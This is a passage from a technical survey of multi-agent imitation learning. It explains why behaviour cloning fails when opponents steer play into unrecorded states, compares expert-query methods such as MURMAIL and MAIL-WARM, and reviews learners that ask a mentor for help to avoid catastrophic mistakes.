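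Freihaut and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game in which this fails. From the unfamiliar state, every pair of actions leads to a different new state. Some of these states favour one player and some the other, and none appears in the recordings. The learner knows where each pair of actions leads but cannot tell which of the new states are good for it. They prove that every method that learns from fixed recordings has an expected Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ) in some game of this kind, even if the learner knows the transition rules and has unlimited recordings. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100, equivalent to losing a point at every step for about 100 steps.

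When an opponent can choose the states, knowing the rules may not help the learner at all, but querying the expert can determine whether it succeeds. With a single agent, by contrast, knowing the rules can reduce the number of demonstrations the learner needs by a factor of up to √H, while querying the expert gives no advantage in the worst case without further assumptions.

### Moves that would be foolish against the expert

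The impossibility result from May concerns games in which an opponent could leave the recorded states without losing anything, even against the expert. It left open whether recordings are sufficient if they cover every best response to the expert. The three-state game shows that they are not. In that game, the opponent's only best response to the expert is to stay out. The recordings cover this fully, so a coverage coefficient computed from best responses to the expert has its lowest possible value, but the clone still loses.

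Freihaut and colleagues call entering state 3 an irrational deviation because a player who tried it against the expert would lose, but a player would gain by doing it against the clone. The recordings therefore have to cover the best responses to any policy the learner might end up with. C_max is the coefficient that accounts for all of these responses, and it is infinite in the three-state game. Even with unlimited data, the clone approaches the expert only in states that occur in the data, so it keeps its weaknesses in other states and the opponent still has reason to go there. This contradicts the May paper's suggestion that the clone's coefficient would equal the expert's with unlimited data.

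The October paper also shows that for every method that learns from fixed recordings, there is a game in which the expert's own coefficient is finite, C_max is infinite and the expected Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60. The simplified game supports this with a larger constant. If its payoffs are divided by three so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value, the learner loses a third of a point per step in at least one of the two versions, for a total of (H − 1)/3 if play remains in state 3.

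When C_max is finite, Freihaut and colleagues prove that the number of recorded runs needed for a Nash gap of ε is at least of order

C_max / ε².

In state 3 of their game, the players play a variant of matching pennies, in which each picks one of two sides and one player wins if the picks match. Neither side is a safe choice, so the expert has to randomize. Two versions of the game have slightly different payoffs, so the expert's probabilities differ between them by an amount of order ε. Telling the versions apart is like telling apart two coins whose chances of landing heads differ by ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Only one run in C_max includes the expert's choice in state 3, so collecting that many observations takes on the order of C_max/ε² runs. With C_max = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 runs, up to a constant. Equilibrium play never enters state 3, so these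 observations have to come from some other source of states.

The payoffs in the proof need a small adjustment. As printed, a learner that mixes evenly in state 3 gets at least 0 whatever the opponent does, so an opponent who can get 0 by staying out has no reason to enter. The argument works if staying out gives the learner almost as much as it would get in state 3 at equilibrium, because then the learner loses something by misjudging its mix.

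### Why cloning is still rate-optimal

Cloning guarantees a Nash gap of ε with on the order of H⁴ S A C_max²/ε² recorded runs, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many recordings. The lower bound has the same dependence on ε, so no other method restricted to recordings can improve on this scaling in the worst case, and Freihaut and colleagues call cloning rate-optimal for this reason. The two bounds still differ by a factor of H⁴ S A C_max, which is enormous in most games, so a method that needs far fewer recordings may exist. If C_max is infinite, every method restricted to recordings fails because the recordings are inadequate.

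Their experiments support this. In the three-state game, cloning did worse as state 3 became rarer in the data, although the coefficient computed from best responses to the expert stayed constant. They also had two agents race to a corner of a three-by-three grid, a game with 72 states. Clones of equilibrium players remained exploitable no matter how much data they received. When the recordings came from a mixture of several equilibria, which visited more states, the clones' exploitability fell but did not reach zero.

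To know in advance whether cloning is safe, a designer would need to estimate C_max, which Freihaut and colleagues report is difficult even for the grid game. The imitation error is a poor substitute. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, even when the whole game is known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error in matching the expert's states and actions is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. No efficient general method is known for that problem.

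### Opponents with nothing to gain

Accurate imitation is enough in some games. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a learner recovers the expert's policy exactly if it matches the frequency of every state-action pair and the expert visits every state. Matching only the state frequencies is not enough, even when the expert visits every state. In one of their two-player examples, the imitators visit the same three states as often as the expert pair but take different actions. The experts earn an average of two thirds of a point per step, while the imitators lose a point per step. Someone who trains a policy from footage that shows positions but not controls could run into this problem.

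Coverage matters much less if each expert plays a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best for its player whatever the others do. An opponent's best response to the clone is then the policy already in the recordings, so it has nothing to gain by leading the clone anywhere new. For n players, the bound is

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the average difference between a clone's and its expert's action probabilities on the expert's states, for the player with the largest difference. It contains no coverage coefficient. With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 40 out of a possible 200. Guaranteeing a gap of 1 would require an ε of 0.000025. In the three-state game, staying out is not a dominant strategy, because entering pays against a careless learner. It would be if even the risky action cost the opponent something.

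The guarantee applies to opponents who pursue the payoffs defined in the game. In a zero-sum game, that includes anyone who wants the learner to lose. It may not include such opponents in traffic, where staying in lane could be the dominant strategy for every driver who wants to get home, but a driver who enjoys watching an automated car fail has different payoffs.

Between dominant strategies and the worst case, Bergerault and colleagues use a measure of how sharply best responses change. Suppose the other players' policies differ from the experts' by at most ε on average over the experts' states. Let δ(ε) be the most by which a player's best response can then differ from its own expert's policy over the same states. It ranges from 0, for dominant strategies, to 2, for a complete change of behaviour. The bound becomes

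Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)².

This is useful only if δ(ε) is small whenever ε is small, which full coverage does not guarantee. In another of their examples, a long chain of states delays the crucial state so much that discounting nearly removes it from the imitation error. A clone that errs only in that state has a tiny ε, yet the opponent's best response changes completely.

Bergerault and colleagues suggest that a bonus for random play would make best responses change more gradually. The bonus could also improve the recordings. In the three-state game, an opponent with this bonus would sometimes enter state 3 against the expert, and the recordings would show the expert playing safe.

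### Features that carry over to new states

The impossibility results treat each state as unrelated to the others, so seeing the expert in states 1 and 2 gives no hint about state 3. Real states have features in common. For example, a driver who has met swerving cars but never a swerving lorry may be able to steer in a similar way. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ratio of state frequencies with a measure of how well the recordings cover features.

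They describe each pair of a state x and an action a by a list of d numbers, φ(x, a), and assume that, against the expert, both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these numbers. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the recordings, plus a small term that makes it invertible, and let φ̄ be the average feature list when a best response to some candidate policy plays the expert. The feature coverage coefficient is

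C_φ = max √(φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄),

with the maximum over candidate policies, their best responses, time steps and players. It is large when an opponent can produce features that the recordings seldom contain. Suppose there are two features, one present in 99% of the recorded steps and the other in the remaining 1%. An opponent who can make the rare feature present all the time gives a C_φ of √(1/0.01) = 10, even if it does so through states that never occurred in the recordings. Cloning then needs a number of runs of order H⁵ d C_φ²/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors and a constant for the scale of the game. The number of states does not appear.

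If state 3 had the same features as a recorded state in which the expert played safe, the clone would play safe in state 3 too, and the opponent would stay out. But features can be too coarse. If every state and action had the same features, C_φ would be 1, its best value, yet the learner could not distinguish a state that calls for braking from one that calls for accelerating. If each state and action had its own feature, the learner could not generalize from recorded states to new ones, and the earlier impossibility result would apply again. Good features leave out only the differences that do not matter, and finding them usually requires knowing the game.

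Viano and colleagues tested this on the same grid race. A clone with a separate feature for each of the 288 state-action pairs fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable. The same was true of a clone with 80 hand-designed features that described how states relate to one another. When the features came from a small linear neural network, exploitability fell to zero as the data grew. All three clones learned from recordings of equilibrium play, so the difference came from how each generalized to new states.

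### From worst cases to large networks

Every impossibility result here means that for each learning method, some game defeats it. This includes large neural networks, but the results do not establish how common such games are. In the two versions of the three-state game, a network must assign some probability to playing safe in state 3, just as a lookup table must, and more recordings of the same kind do not help. Training on much other data might give a network good evidence that one action is safer. The theorems do not rule this out, because their games contain no such evidence. Even so, a network that responds correctly in most unrecorded states may lose as much as before if an opponent can keep bringing about a state in which it responds wrongly.

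Recordings of people are also more varied than the theory assumes. The proofs mostly use data from equilibrium players, who never make a foolish move. Real opponents occasionally enter state 3, and the recordings then show how the expert responds. This can make an infinite coverage coefficient finite, though it may still be very large. If a state occurs in one recorded run in a million and an opponent can bring it about every time, the lower bound implies that the learner needs on the order of a million times as many runs as would otherwise be enough.

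The Nash gap assumes an opponent who has found the best possible response. Finding that response is hard in a large game, so actual opponents may do less damage. Viano and colleagues could not compute exploitability for Connect4, a game in which the first player can always force a win, so they played a neural clone of a perfect first player against opponents of different strengths. The clone won none of its games against an approximate best response or a nearly perfect solver. As they added more noise to the solver's play, the clone's win rate rose to 5%, 21%, 40% and then 54%. A network trained with a queryable expert won between 21% and 97% of its games against the same opponents. The weaker opponents must also have taken the clone into positions that perfect players never reach, but they were less able to exploit its mistakes there.

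The largest game in these papers is Connect4, so they include no direct measurements of networks with billions of parameters. They do show that a network can be exploitable for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Tic-Tac-Toe has only a few thousand positions, and perfect play always ends in a draw. A neural network trained to imitate perfect players was still exploitable, but a network of the same kind that was also trained on the expert's responses to unusual moves was not.

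## Asking the expert about states an opponent could reach

The clone in the three-state game loses because it never learned what the expert does in state 3. A single query to the expert could supply that action, but plain DAgger would never make it, because DAgger queries the expert only in states that come up while the learner trains. If both players are clones of the equilibrium players, the opponent's clone stays out of state 3 in every round, and so does the expert opponent if it is given control. The learner's error on the states it visits is zero from the start, so DAgger has nothing to correct.

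Practice in the environment does not solve the problem either, as Tang and colleagues proved for inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers make a practice opponent enter state 3 a thousand times. The learner finds out where each action leads, but in this setting it never sees the payoffs, so it still cannot tell the safe action from the risky one. Go programs can learn from losing when developers retrain them against an attacker, but only because they see the score. Without the score, a learner needs both an opponent that reaches the right states and an expert who says what to do in them. Proposed methods differ mainly in how they choose that opponent.

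### Trying every deviation

Tang and colleagues extended DAgger to games with a method called BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions). The learner is again a mediator that recommends actions to a group.

1. Clone the expert mediator from recordings.
2. Choose one agent and one deviation, which is a rule for what that agent does in each state after each recommendation. Run the learner with this agent following the rule and everyone else obeying.
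3. Ask the expert what it would have recommended in each state that came up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every deviation open to every agent.
5. Use a no-regret method to retrain the learner against its error under the worst deviation, then go back to step 2. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the learner's average error is at most ε under every deviation, the regret gap is at most of order εuH. With u = 2, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2, compared with cloning's bound of 20 when the rarest state in the recordings had a frequency of 0.01. In the three-state game, "always enter" is one of the deviations, so the expert has to give an action for state 3 in the first round. The guarantee covers every deviation the game allows, so an opponent gains nothing by waiting until after training to deviate.

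The difficulty is the number of possible deviations. In the grid race with 72 states and four moves, a deviation specifies a move for each of 288 combinations of state and recommendation, so there are 4²⁸⁸, or about 10¹⁷³, deviations. Tang and colleagues call their algorithms idealized, report no experiments and leave practical versions to later work.

Their other method, MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), needs no queries. It also runs the learner under every deviation, but only to measure how often each state occurs. It then trains on the original recordings with new weights, minimizing

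max over deviations φ of the recorded average of [d_φ(s) / d_E(s)] × error(s),

where d_φ(s) is the frequency of state s under the deviation and d_E(s) its frequency in the recordings. If a state makes up a thousandth of the recordings and a deviation makes it half of all play, an error there counts 500 times. The regret gap is again at most of order εuH, but ε is now the weighted error, which is harder to make small. Among 10,000 recorded steps that state appears about ten times, and under this deviation half the weight rests on those ten examples. If the state never appears, the ratio is infinite and the method fails.

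### Asking where the best response goes

Most deviations are no use to an opponent who wants the learner to lose. In their May 2025 paper, Freihaut and colleagues therefore consider only the most damaging one. Their method MAIL-BRO assumes a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes one player's policy and returns the other player's best response to it. For each player:

1. Get the opponent's best response to the current learner from the oracle.
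2. Run the learner against this opponent and pick one of the resulting states at random.
3. Ask the expert for an action in that state.
4. Multiply the learner's probability for each action a there by exp(−ηg), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is a learning rate, and g is π(a | s) − 1 for the action the expert chose and π(a | s) for the others.
5. After K rounds, choose one of the K policies at random as the result.

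In the three-state game, a learner that plays safe in state 3 with probability 0.5 loses to an opponent who enters, so the oracle's opponent enters and the expert answers "safe". With η = 1, the learner's probability of playing safe rises to 0.73. This is still below 0.75, the point at which the opponent stops gaining by entering, so the opponent enters again, and a second answer raises the probability to 0.82. The opponent's best response is now to stay out. The learner's policy in state 3 still differs from the expert's, but no opponent can gain from the difference.

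The number of expert queries needed to reach a Nash gap of ε grows as ε⁻⁴. Freihaut and colleagues bound the gap by the square root of the average squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, so a gap of ε requires an average squared difference of order ε². After K no-regret updates, that average falls in proportion to 1/√K, so K must be of order ε⁻⁴.

The oracle is a strong assumption because finding a best response requires the payoffs, which the learner does not know. Engineers who do know them could train an attacker instead, but it may miss the best response. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on learning policies for thousands of agents from fixed data, estimates exploitability by building three attackers with different methods and keeping the most damaging one. It still treats the result as only a lower bound, because a better attacker might gain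 more. With a weak attacker, MAIL-BRO would also fail to ask the expert about states that a better opponent could find later.

### Asking where the learner and the expert disagree

MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning), from the same paper, needs neither the payoffs nor an oracle. Its opponent seeks out states where the learner's action probabilities differ most from the expert's. The opponent's reward in state s is

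Σₐ [π_E(a | s) − π(a | s)]²,

where π_E is the expert's policy and π the learner's. Nobody has to know π_E to estimate this. The engineers ask the expert for two independent actions A and A′ in the same state and compute

1[A = A′] − 2π(A | s) + Σₐ π(a | s)²,

where the first term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The average of this quantity equals the reward. If the expert always plays safe and the learner does so half the time, for example, both come to 0.5.

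In each round the engineers train this opponent from scratch by reinforcement learning, run the learner against it, and update the learner from one further expert answer, as in MAIL-BRO. The guarantee holds because no opponent, including the unknown best response, can find more disagreement than the one trained to find it. This generality requires about ε⁻⁸ queries in total, because the method needs about ε⁻⁴ rounds and training the opponent takes about ε⁻⁴ queries in each. Many of the answers concern disagreements that no opponent could benefit from.

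Freihaut and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the work, though their proof does not cover them. Engineers can start training each opponent from the previous round's opponent and reuse the expert's answers collected while training that earlier one. They can also begin with a policy cloned from existing recordings, so that the opponent mostly explores states missing from those recordings.

### Exploring before imitating

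MAIL-WARM, which Freihaut and colleagues introduced in October 2025, separates exploration from imitation. The opponent no longer adapts to the learner, so it does not need retraining as the learner improves.

1. Let the expert play one side. For each state and each time step, train an explorer on the other side whose only reward is for reaching that state at that step. With S states and H steps, this makes S × H separate training problems. Keep the policies that each one produces.
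2. Run the expert against explorers drawn at random from this collection, and record the states and the expert's actions.
3. Swap sides and do the same for the other player's expert.
4. Clone each expert from its new recordings.

The last step is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the impossibility results don't apply because the explorers have changed the data. Freihaut and colleagues prove that, in a game with S states, A actions and H steps, no opponent facing the expert can make any state-action pair more than 2SAH times as common as it is in the new recordings. The bound excludes states that every opponent has at most a tiny probability of reaching, but these add little to the loss. The coverage coefficient, which may have been infinite before, is now at most 2SAH, or 5,760 for a game with 72 states, four actions and ten steps.

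All the recorded states come from games against the expert, although a real opponent will face the clone. These states are enough because, as in the derivation of the εH² bound, the expert and the clone pass through the same states against a given opponent until the clone's first mistake. Zhang and colleagues' noisy demonstrations use a similar idea for a single agent.

MAIL-WARM needs about ε⁻² queries. No method can improve on that rate, because the matching-pennies argument for recordings applies to queries too, even in a game with one state. The table compares the five methods at ε = 0.1, leaving out all other factors.

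| Method | What it requires | Growth in queries | Queries at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADES | Queryable expert, a run for every deviation | Not given | Not given |
| MALICE | Recordings of every state, a run for every deviation | None | None |
| MAIL-BRO | Queryable expert, best-response oracle | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Queryable expert, a newly trained opponent each round | ε⁻⁸ | 10⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Queryable expert who plays against explorers | ε⁻² | 10² |

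The omitted factors are large. MAIL-WARM's full bound is of order H⁷S³A³/ε², or about 2 × 10¹⁶ queries for the game with 72 states, four actions and ten steps. MURMAIL's bound is of order S⁴A⁵/((1 − γ)¹² ε⁸), or about 3 × 10³⁰ queries with γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a similar horizon. These are worst-case guarantees, and engineers who could set up any position directly might ask the expert about all 72 states. The bounds are more useful for comparing methods. MAIL-WARM's bound, measured in runs of the game, is lower than cloning's only when C_max exceeds roughly HSA, which is 2,880 here. If opponents can't make any state that much more common than it is in the recordings, the theory gives no reason to prefer queries.

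### Tests in small games

In experiments too, cloning can be the better choice when the recordings have good coverage. In May, Freihaut and colleagues tested MURMAIL on a seven-state version of their impossibility game, averaging over 1,000 runs. The game has two equilibrium paths, and they controlled coverage by changing how often the experts took each. When the experts took both paths equally often, cloning approached equilibrium with less data than MURMAIL. When the experts took only one path, cloning stayed exploitable however much data it had, while MURMAIL continued to improve. Cloning was also faster in a randomly generated ten-state game where play could start in any state, so the recordings covered every state.

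The October paper's test of cloning in the three-state game shows how much one expert answer can help. In this version of the game, one action in state 3 always earns the learner 1 point, and the other earns 0 or −12 depending on the opponent. A clone with no data on state 3 picks at random, so the opponent can push its average score down to −5.5. A single recorded visit to state 3 reduces the clone's exploitability to zero. If a quarter of the runs pass through state 3, it takes four runs on average to record the first visit. If no runs reach state 3, more recordings won't help, but asking the expert about that state could supply the same information in one answer.

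In the 72-state grid race, Freihaut and colleagues compared cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM over ten random seeds. Both players start three steps from the goal, and the expert policies come from a program that solves the game. The policies learned by MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM became less exploitable as the methods collected more answers, whether the expert followed one equilibrium or a mixture of several. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer answers than MURMAIL, as the theory predicts, and far fewer than its own bound suggests. One reason is that an expert's policy rules out many states. If the expert never moves to a certain corner, no explorer can reach a state where the expert is in that corner.

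### From tables to neural networks

A separate explorer for every state and time step is out of the question in a large game. Viano and colleagues use one explorer per side and reward it for finding unfamiliar features. If φ is the feature list of a state and action, and Λ adds up φφᵀ over everything seen so far, starting from the identity matrix, the reward is

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

When each state-action pair has its own feature, the reward for a pair already visited n times is 1/√(n + 1). It falls from 1 at the first visit to 0.1 at the hundredth. When states share features, visiting one also lowers the reward for similar ones, so the explorer doesn't have to visit them all.

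The number of queries is of order H⁷d⁴/ε², where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the game. It does not depend on the number of states or the coverage coefficient. In the grid race, interactive learning removed the exploitability seen with cloning, both with 288 separate features and with 80 hand-designed ones. It was faster with the 80, as expected, because the bound on queries is about 170 times smaller for them.

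For board games, Viano and colleagues replaced the fixed features with the inner layers of a neural network that learns to predict how much exploration reward each move will eventually bring. The explorer plays against a perfect solver, the solver's moves go into a dataset, and a second network clones them. This is how they trained the Tic-Tac-Toe player that opponents could not exploit. In Connect4, which has more than four trillion positions, they ran 30,000 rounds of exploration. The table compares the results with those of the clone.

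| Opponent | Randomness of its moves | Wins with queries | Wins with cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | Not measured | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.96 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 1.25 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 1.45 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 1.59 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 1.69 | 97% | 54% |

Randomness here means entropy, and an opponent choosing among the seven columns at random would have an entropy of about 1.95. The noisiest solver came fairly close to that, yet the clone of a perfect player won only about half of its games against it.

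The approximate best response deliberately steers the learner into unfamiliar positions. While it is losing by the solver's scores, it picks at random among inferior moves that don't lose at once, because perfect play would only delay defeat in familiar positions. It switches to perfect play as soon as the learner makes a mistake that gives away the win. The solver that taught the network would have won every game against this opponent, so querying the expert helped a great deal but left most of the weakness in place. It is unclear from the win rates whether the explorer missed the crucial positions or the network failed to learn the solver's answers in them.

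Viano and colleagues also tested whether random exploration works as well as their learned explorer. On a five-by-five grid, it worked slightly better. They then built a chain of states in which an opponent can exploit the learner only after one particular sequence of moves, which random play takes more than a hundred attempts on average to find. Random exploration did poorly there, while the learned explorer found the sequence and the final policy had zero exploitability. Adding random opponents to training may therefore protect against weaknesses that are easy to find by chance, but not against those that take a specific sequence of moves to reach.

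### What the methods assume about the expert

In all these experiments, the expert was a program that could compute an equilibrium move in any position. People are less reliable in strange situations, and often there is nobody to ask. Recorded traffic doesn't show what drivers would have done if another car had swerved. Counterfactual validity is whether imitated behaviour stays realistic once events depart from the recordings. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls it "the most fundamental concern about multi-agent imitation". Engineers could ask a driver in a simulator, but someone who has never faced a head-on attacker may not know what they would do on the road.

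The number of answers matters too, because an expert who takes ten seconds per answer would need about 17 minutes for 100 answers, 28 hours for 10,000 and more than 30 years for 100 million. MURMAIL also needs two independent answers to the same question. Suppose an expert chooses evenly between two actions but, when asked twice, repeats the first answer for consistency. A learner that copies this expert perfectly would appear to disagree with it by 0.5 instead of 0, and the opponent would keep returning to a state where the learner has nothing left to learn.

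The assumption that the expert plays an equilibrium matters less. In a zero-sum game, an expert pair that isn't at equilibrium adds at most its own exploitability to the learner's. Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for mediators. If agents can gain at most δ₁ by disobeying the expert and the regret gap is at most δ₂, they can gain at most δ₁ + δ₂ by disobeying the learner. A learner trained on human answers would therefore inherit human weaknesses but need not add many of its own. If the expert has a dominant strategy, Bergerault and colleagues' bound applies and queries may be unnecessary. Outside zero-sum games, the answers should also come from a single equilibrium. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a learner that mixes them will crash.

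MAIL-WARM and the methods of Viano and colleagues require the expert to play against explorers that try to reach every possible state. A solver can do this for millions of games at no risk. On a real road, the explorer would have to swerve at a human driver repeatedly to record the response. BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL put the learner in control and ask the expert only for advice, which protects the expert but exposes a partly trained learner to the same attacks. For driving, either approach would have to run in a simulator, and its results would depend on how realistically the simulator handles rare events.

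Exploration also requires a list of the opponent's possible actions. In Connect4, the opponent can only choose among seven columns. On a street, the explorer can only try manoeuvres that the engineers thought to include, and the guarantees do not cover an opponent who does something else. This may be the hardest assumption to meet outside games, because a better expert or a longer search would not reveal a missing action.

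The bounds for BLADES and MALICE are useful only if mistakes are recoverable, and a car crash is not. Freihaut and colleagues do not assume recoverability, but their bounds include high powers of the horizon to allow for the worst case. For crashes, it would be most useful to ask the expert about states a few seconds earlier, when a good driver could still have left more room.

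## Theory of learners that may ask for help during use

Exploration before deployment covers only the manoeuvres that engineers thought to include. A learner that can still ask for help during use doesn't need anyone to predict the opponent's manoeuvres, because it can ask about a state the opponent has already brought about. In the three-state game, a clone could stop on reaching state 3 and ask the expert what to do, and it would know the answer next time.

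Asking for help works only if the learner recognizes that it needs help and the helper answers while a good action is still available. If there is no helper, the learner may abstain instead, as when a car pulls over.

### Rejecting inputs in a batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that answers yes or no to each input or rejects it. The adversary knows the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm. It can replace any number of test inputs with inputs of its choice, but it cannot change which answer is correct for a given input. The correct answers must follow some rule from a known class, whose richness is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the gap is below some threshold" have a VC dimension of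 1, because no such rule brakes at a long gap but not at a shorter one.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works on a whole batch of test inputs at once.

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

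The correct rule itself agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs, counting only those not yet rejected, the correct rule would disagree with it too often for the algorithm to stop. Rejectron also rejects few genuine inputs, because it never rejects a training example and genuine inputs come from the same distribution. For a batch of n test inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share it gets wrong and the share of genuine inputs it rejects are each at most

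√(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 6%. Rejectron may reject any number of the adversary's own inputs, so if the adversary replaces half the batch, Rejectron may reject up to about 56% of it.

Working in batches suits a website that can recheck a day's uploaded images together, but a self-driving car has to steer before the journey's later inputs arrive. The guarantee also permits about 6,000 errors in 100,000 inputs, which is far too many if a single error can kill someone.

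### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that acts one step at a time in a world that never resets. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

1. Keep the plausible models, meaning those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable, including the model itself.
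2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose one plausible model brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while another brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.4. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it and asks for help the rest of the time, so it brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. In state 3 of the three-state game, one plausible model might always play safe and another always take the risk. The lowest probability for each action is then zero, so the learner always asks.

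Let w be the prior weight of the true model, A the number of actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

This holds in any environment, including a hostile one that reacts to everything the learner does. It implies that the expected number of requests in the first t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so requests become rarer over time. But the constant is very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 4.8 trillion, so the bound allows the learner to ask at every step for about the first 4.8 trillion steps.

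In a small simulation where nobody was trying to confuse the learner, it needed far less help. The learner imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it began with about half a million possible models. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The learner asked for help 487 times on average over 20 runs, and no client ever left.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of a bad event relative to its probability when the demonstrator always acts. The bound assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. A hostile driver who reacts only to the car's movements satisfies this assumption, but one who attacks only when nobody has a hand on the wheel does not. As long as the true model stays plausible, the learner cannot cause an event that the demonstrator would never cause. The bound is very weak for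 events that are merely unlikely. With the numbers above, the demonstrator's probability of causing the event in a single step would have to be below about 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰⁰ for the bound to fall to 1%.

The guarantees also require the true model to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since no computational model will ever match a real demonstrator exactly.

### When one mistake is fatal

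A low average error is not enough if a single mistake can be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A learner with a 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe at all of them. The aim is for the learner to do nearly as well as a mentor while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

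They describe each state by n numbers and assume that advice carries over to similar states. If the learner takes the action that the mentor would take in a nearby state, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. They prove that, even under this assumption, a learner that asks for help at a vanishing fraction of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid.

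The proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose the states are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 30,000 sections, and L = 1. A wrong action then carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 120,000. A learner that asks the mentor for help 1,000 times in a million steps must guess in at least 29,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even with no opponent choosing the states, it has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

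The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. If an opponent may choose every state, a finite Littlestone dimension is enough. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when the learner sees the right answer after each prediction. Even the braking-threshold rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension if gaps can take any value. An opponent can keep presenting a gap between the longest one known to call for braking and the shortest one known not to, and some threshold will always make the learner's latest guess wrong. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can still succeed with some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension, but they leave open whether it can succeed with every class of finite VC dimension. If the opponent can only choose a distribution of states that isn't too concentrated,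 a finite VC dimension is enough.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights using the mentor's answers. It makes some of its requests for help at random. When a candidate proposes an action, the algorithm looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor for help. The random requests keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each mistake.

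In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved new bounds that allow fewer requests for help but a somewhat larger shortfall in safety. The table shows how the bounds from both papers, which define the shortfall slightly differently, scale for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state | Requests, 2024 | Requests, 2025 | Shortfall, 2024 | Shortfall, 2025 |
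|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

When ten numbers describe each state, the learner may ask for help at more than half of the first million steps and still be much less safe than the mentor. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so a car would need a far more compact description of the road.

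The 2024 guarantee compares the learner with the mentor in the states that the learner meets, so a crash does not count against the learner if an opponent has led it into a position where even the mentor would crash. The 2025 paper also covers total reward when actions have permanent effects, and compares the learner with a mentor who acts from the beginning. Under standard learning assumptions, the average shortfall per step and the rate of requests for help both fall towards zero. But the world must now follow fixed transition probabilities, so an opponent can take part only if its strategy is also fixed.

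### Gates in robot learning

Roboticists use simpler rules for when to ask for help, mainly to save the teacher's time and prevent accidents during DAgger training. SafeDAgger, introduced in 2017 for simulated driving, predicts the imitator's error and asks for help when the prediction passes a threshold. EnsembleDAgger trains several imitators and hands control to the expert when they disagree or when the imitator's action is too far from the expert's. According to Cohen and colleagues, EnsembleDAgger queries the expert much more than SafeDAgger does but makes the imitator more robust. ThriftyDAgger also asks for help in states it estimates to be risky, and it aims for a fixed rate of requests.

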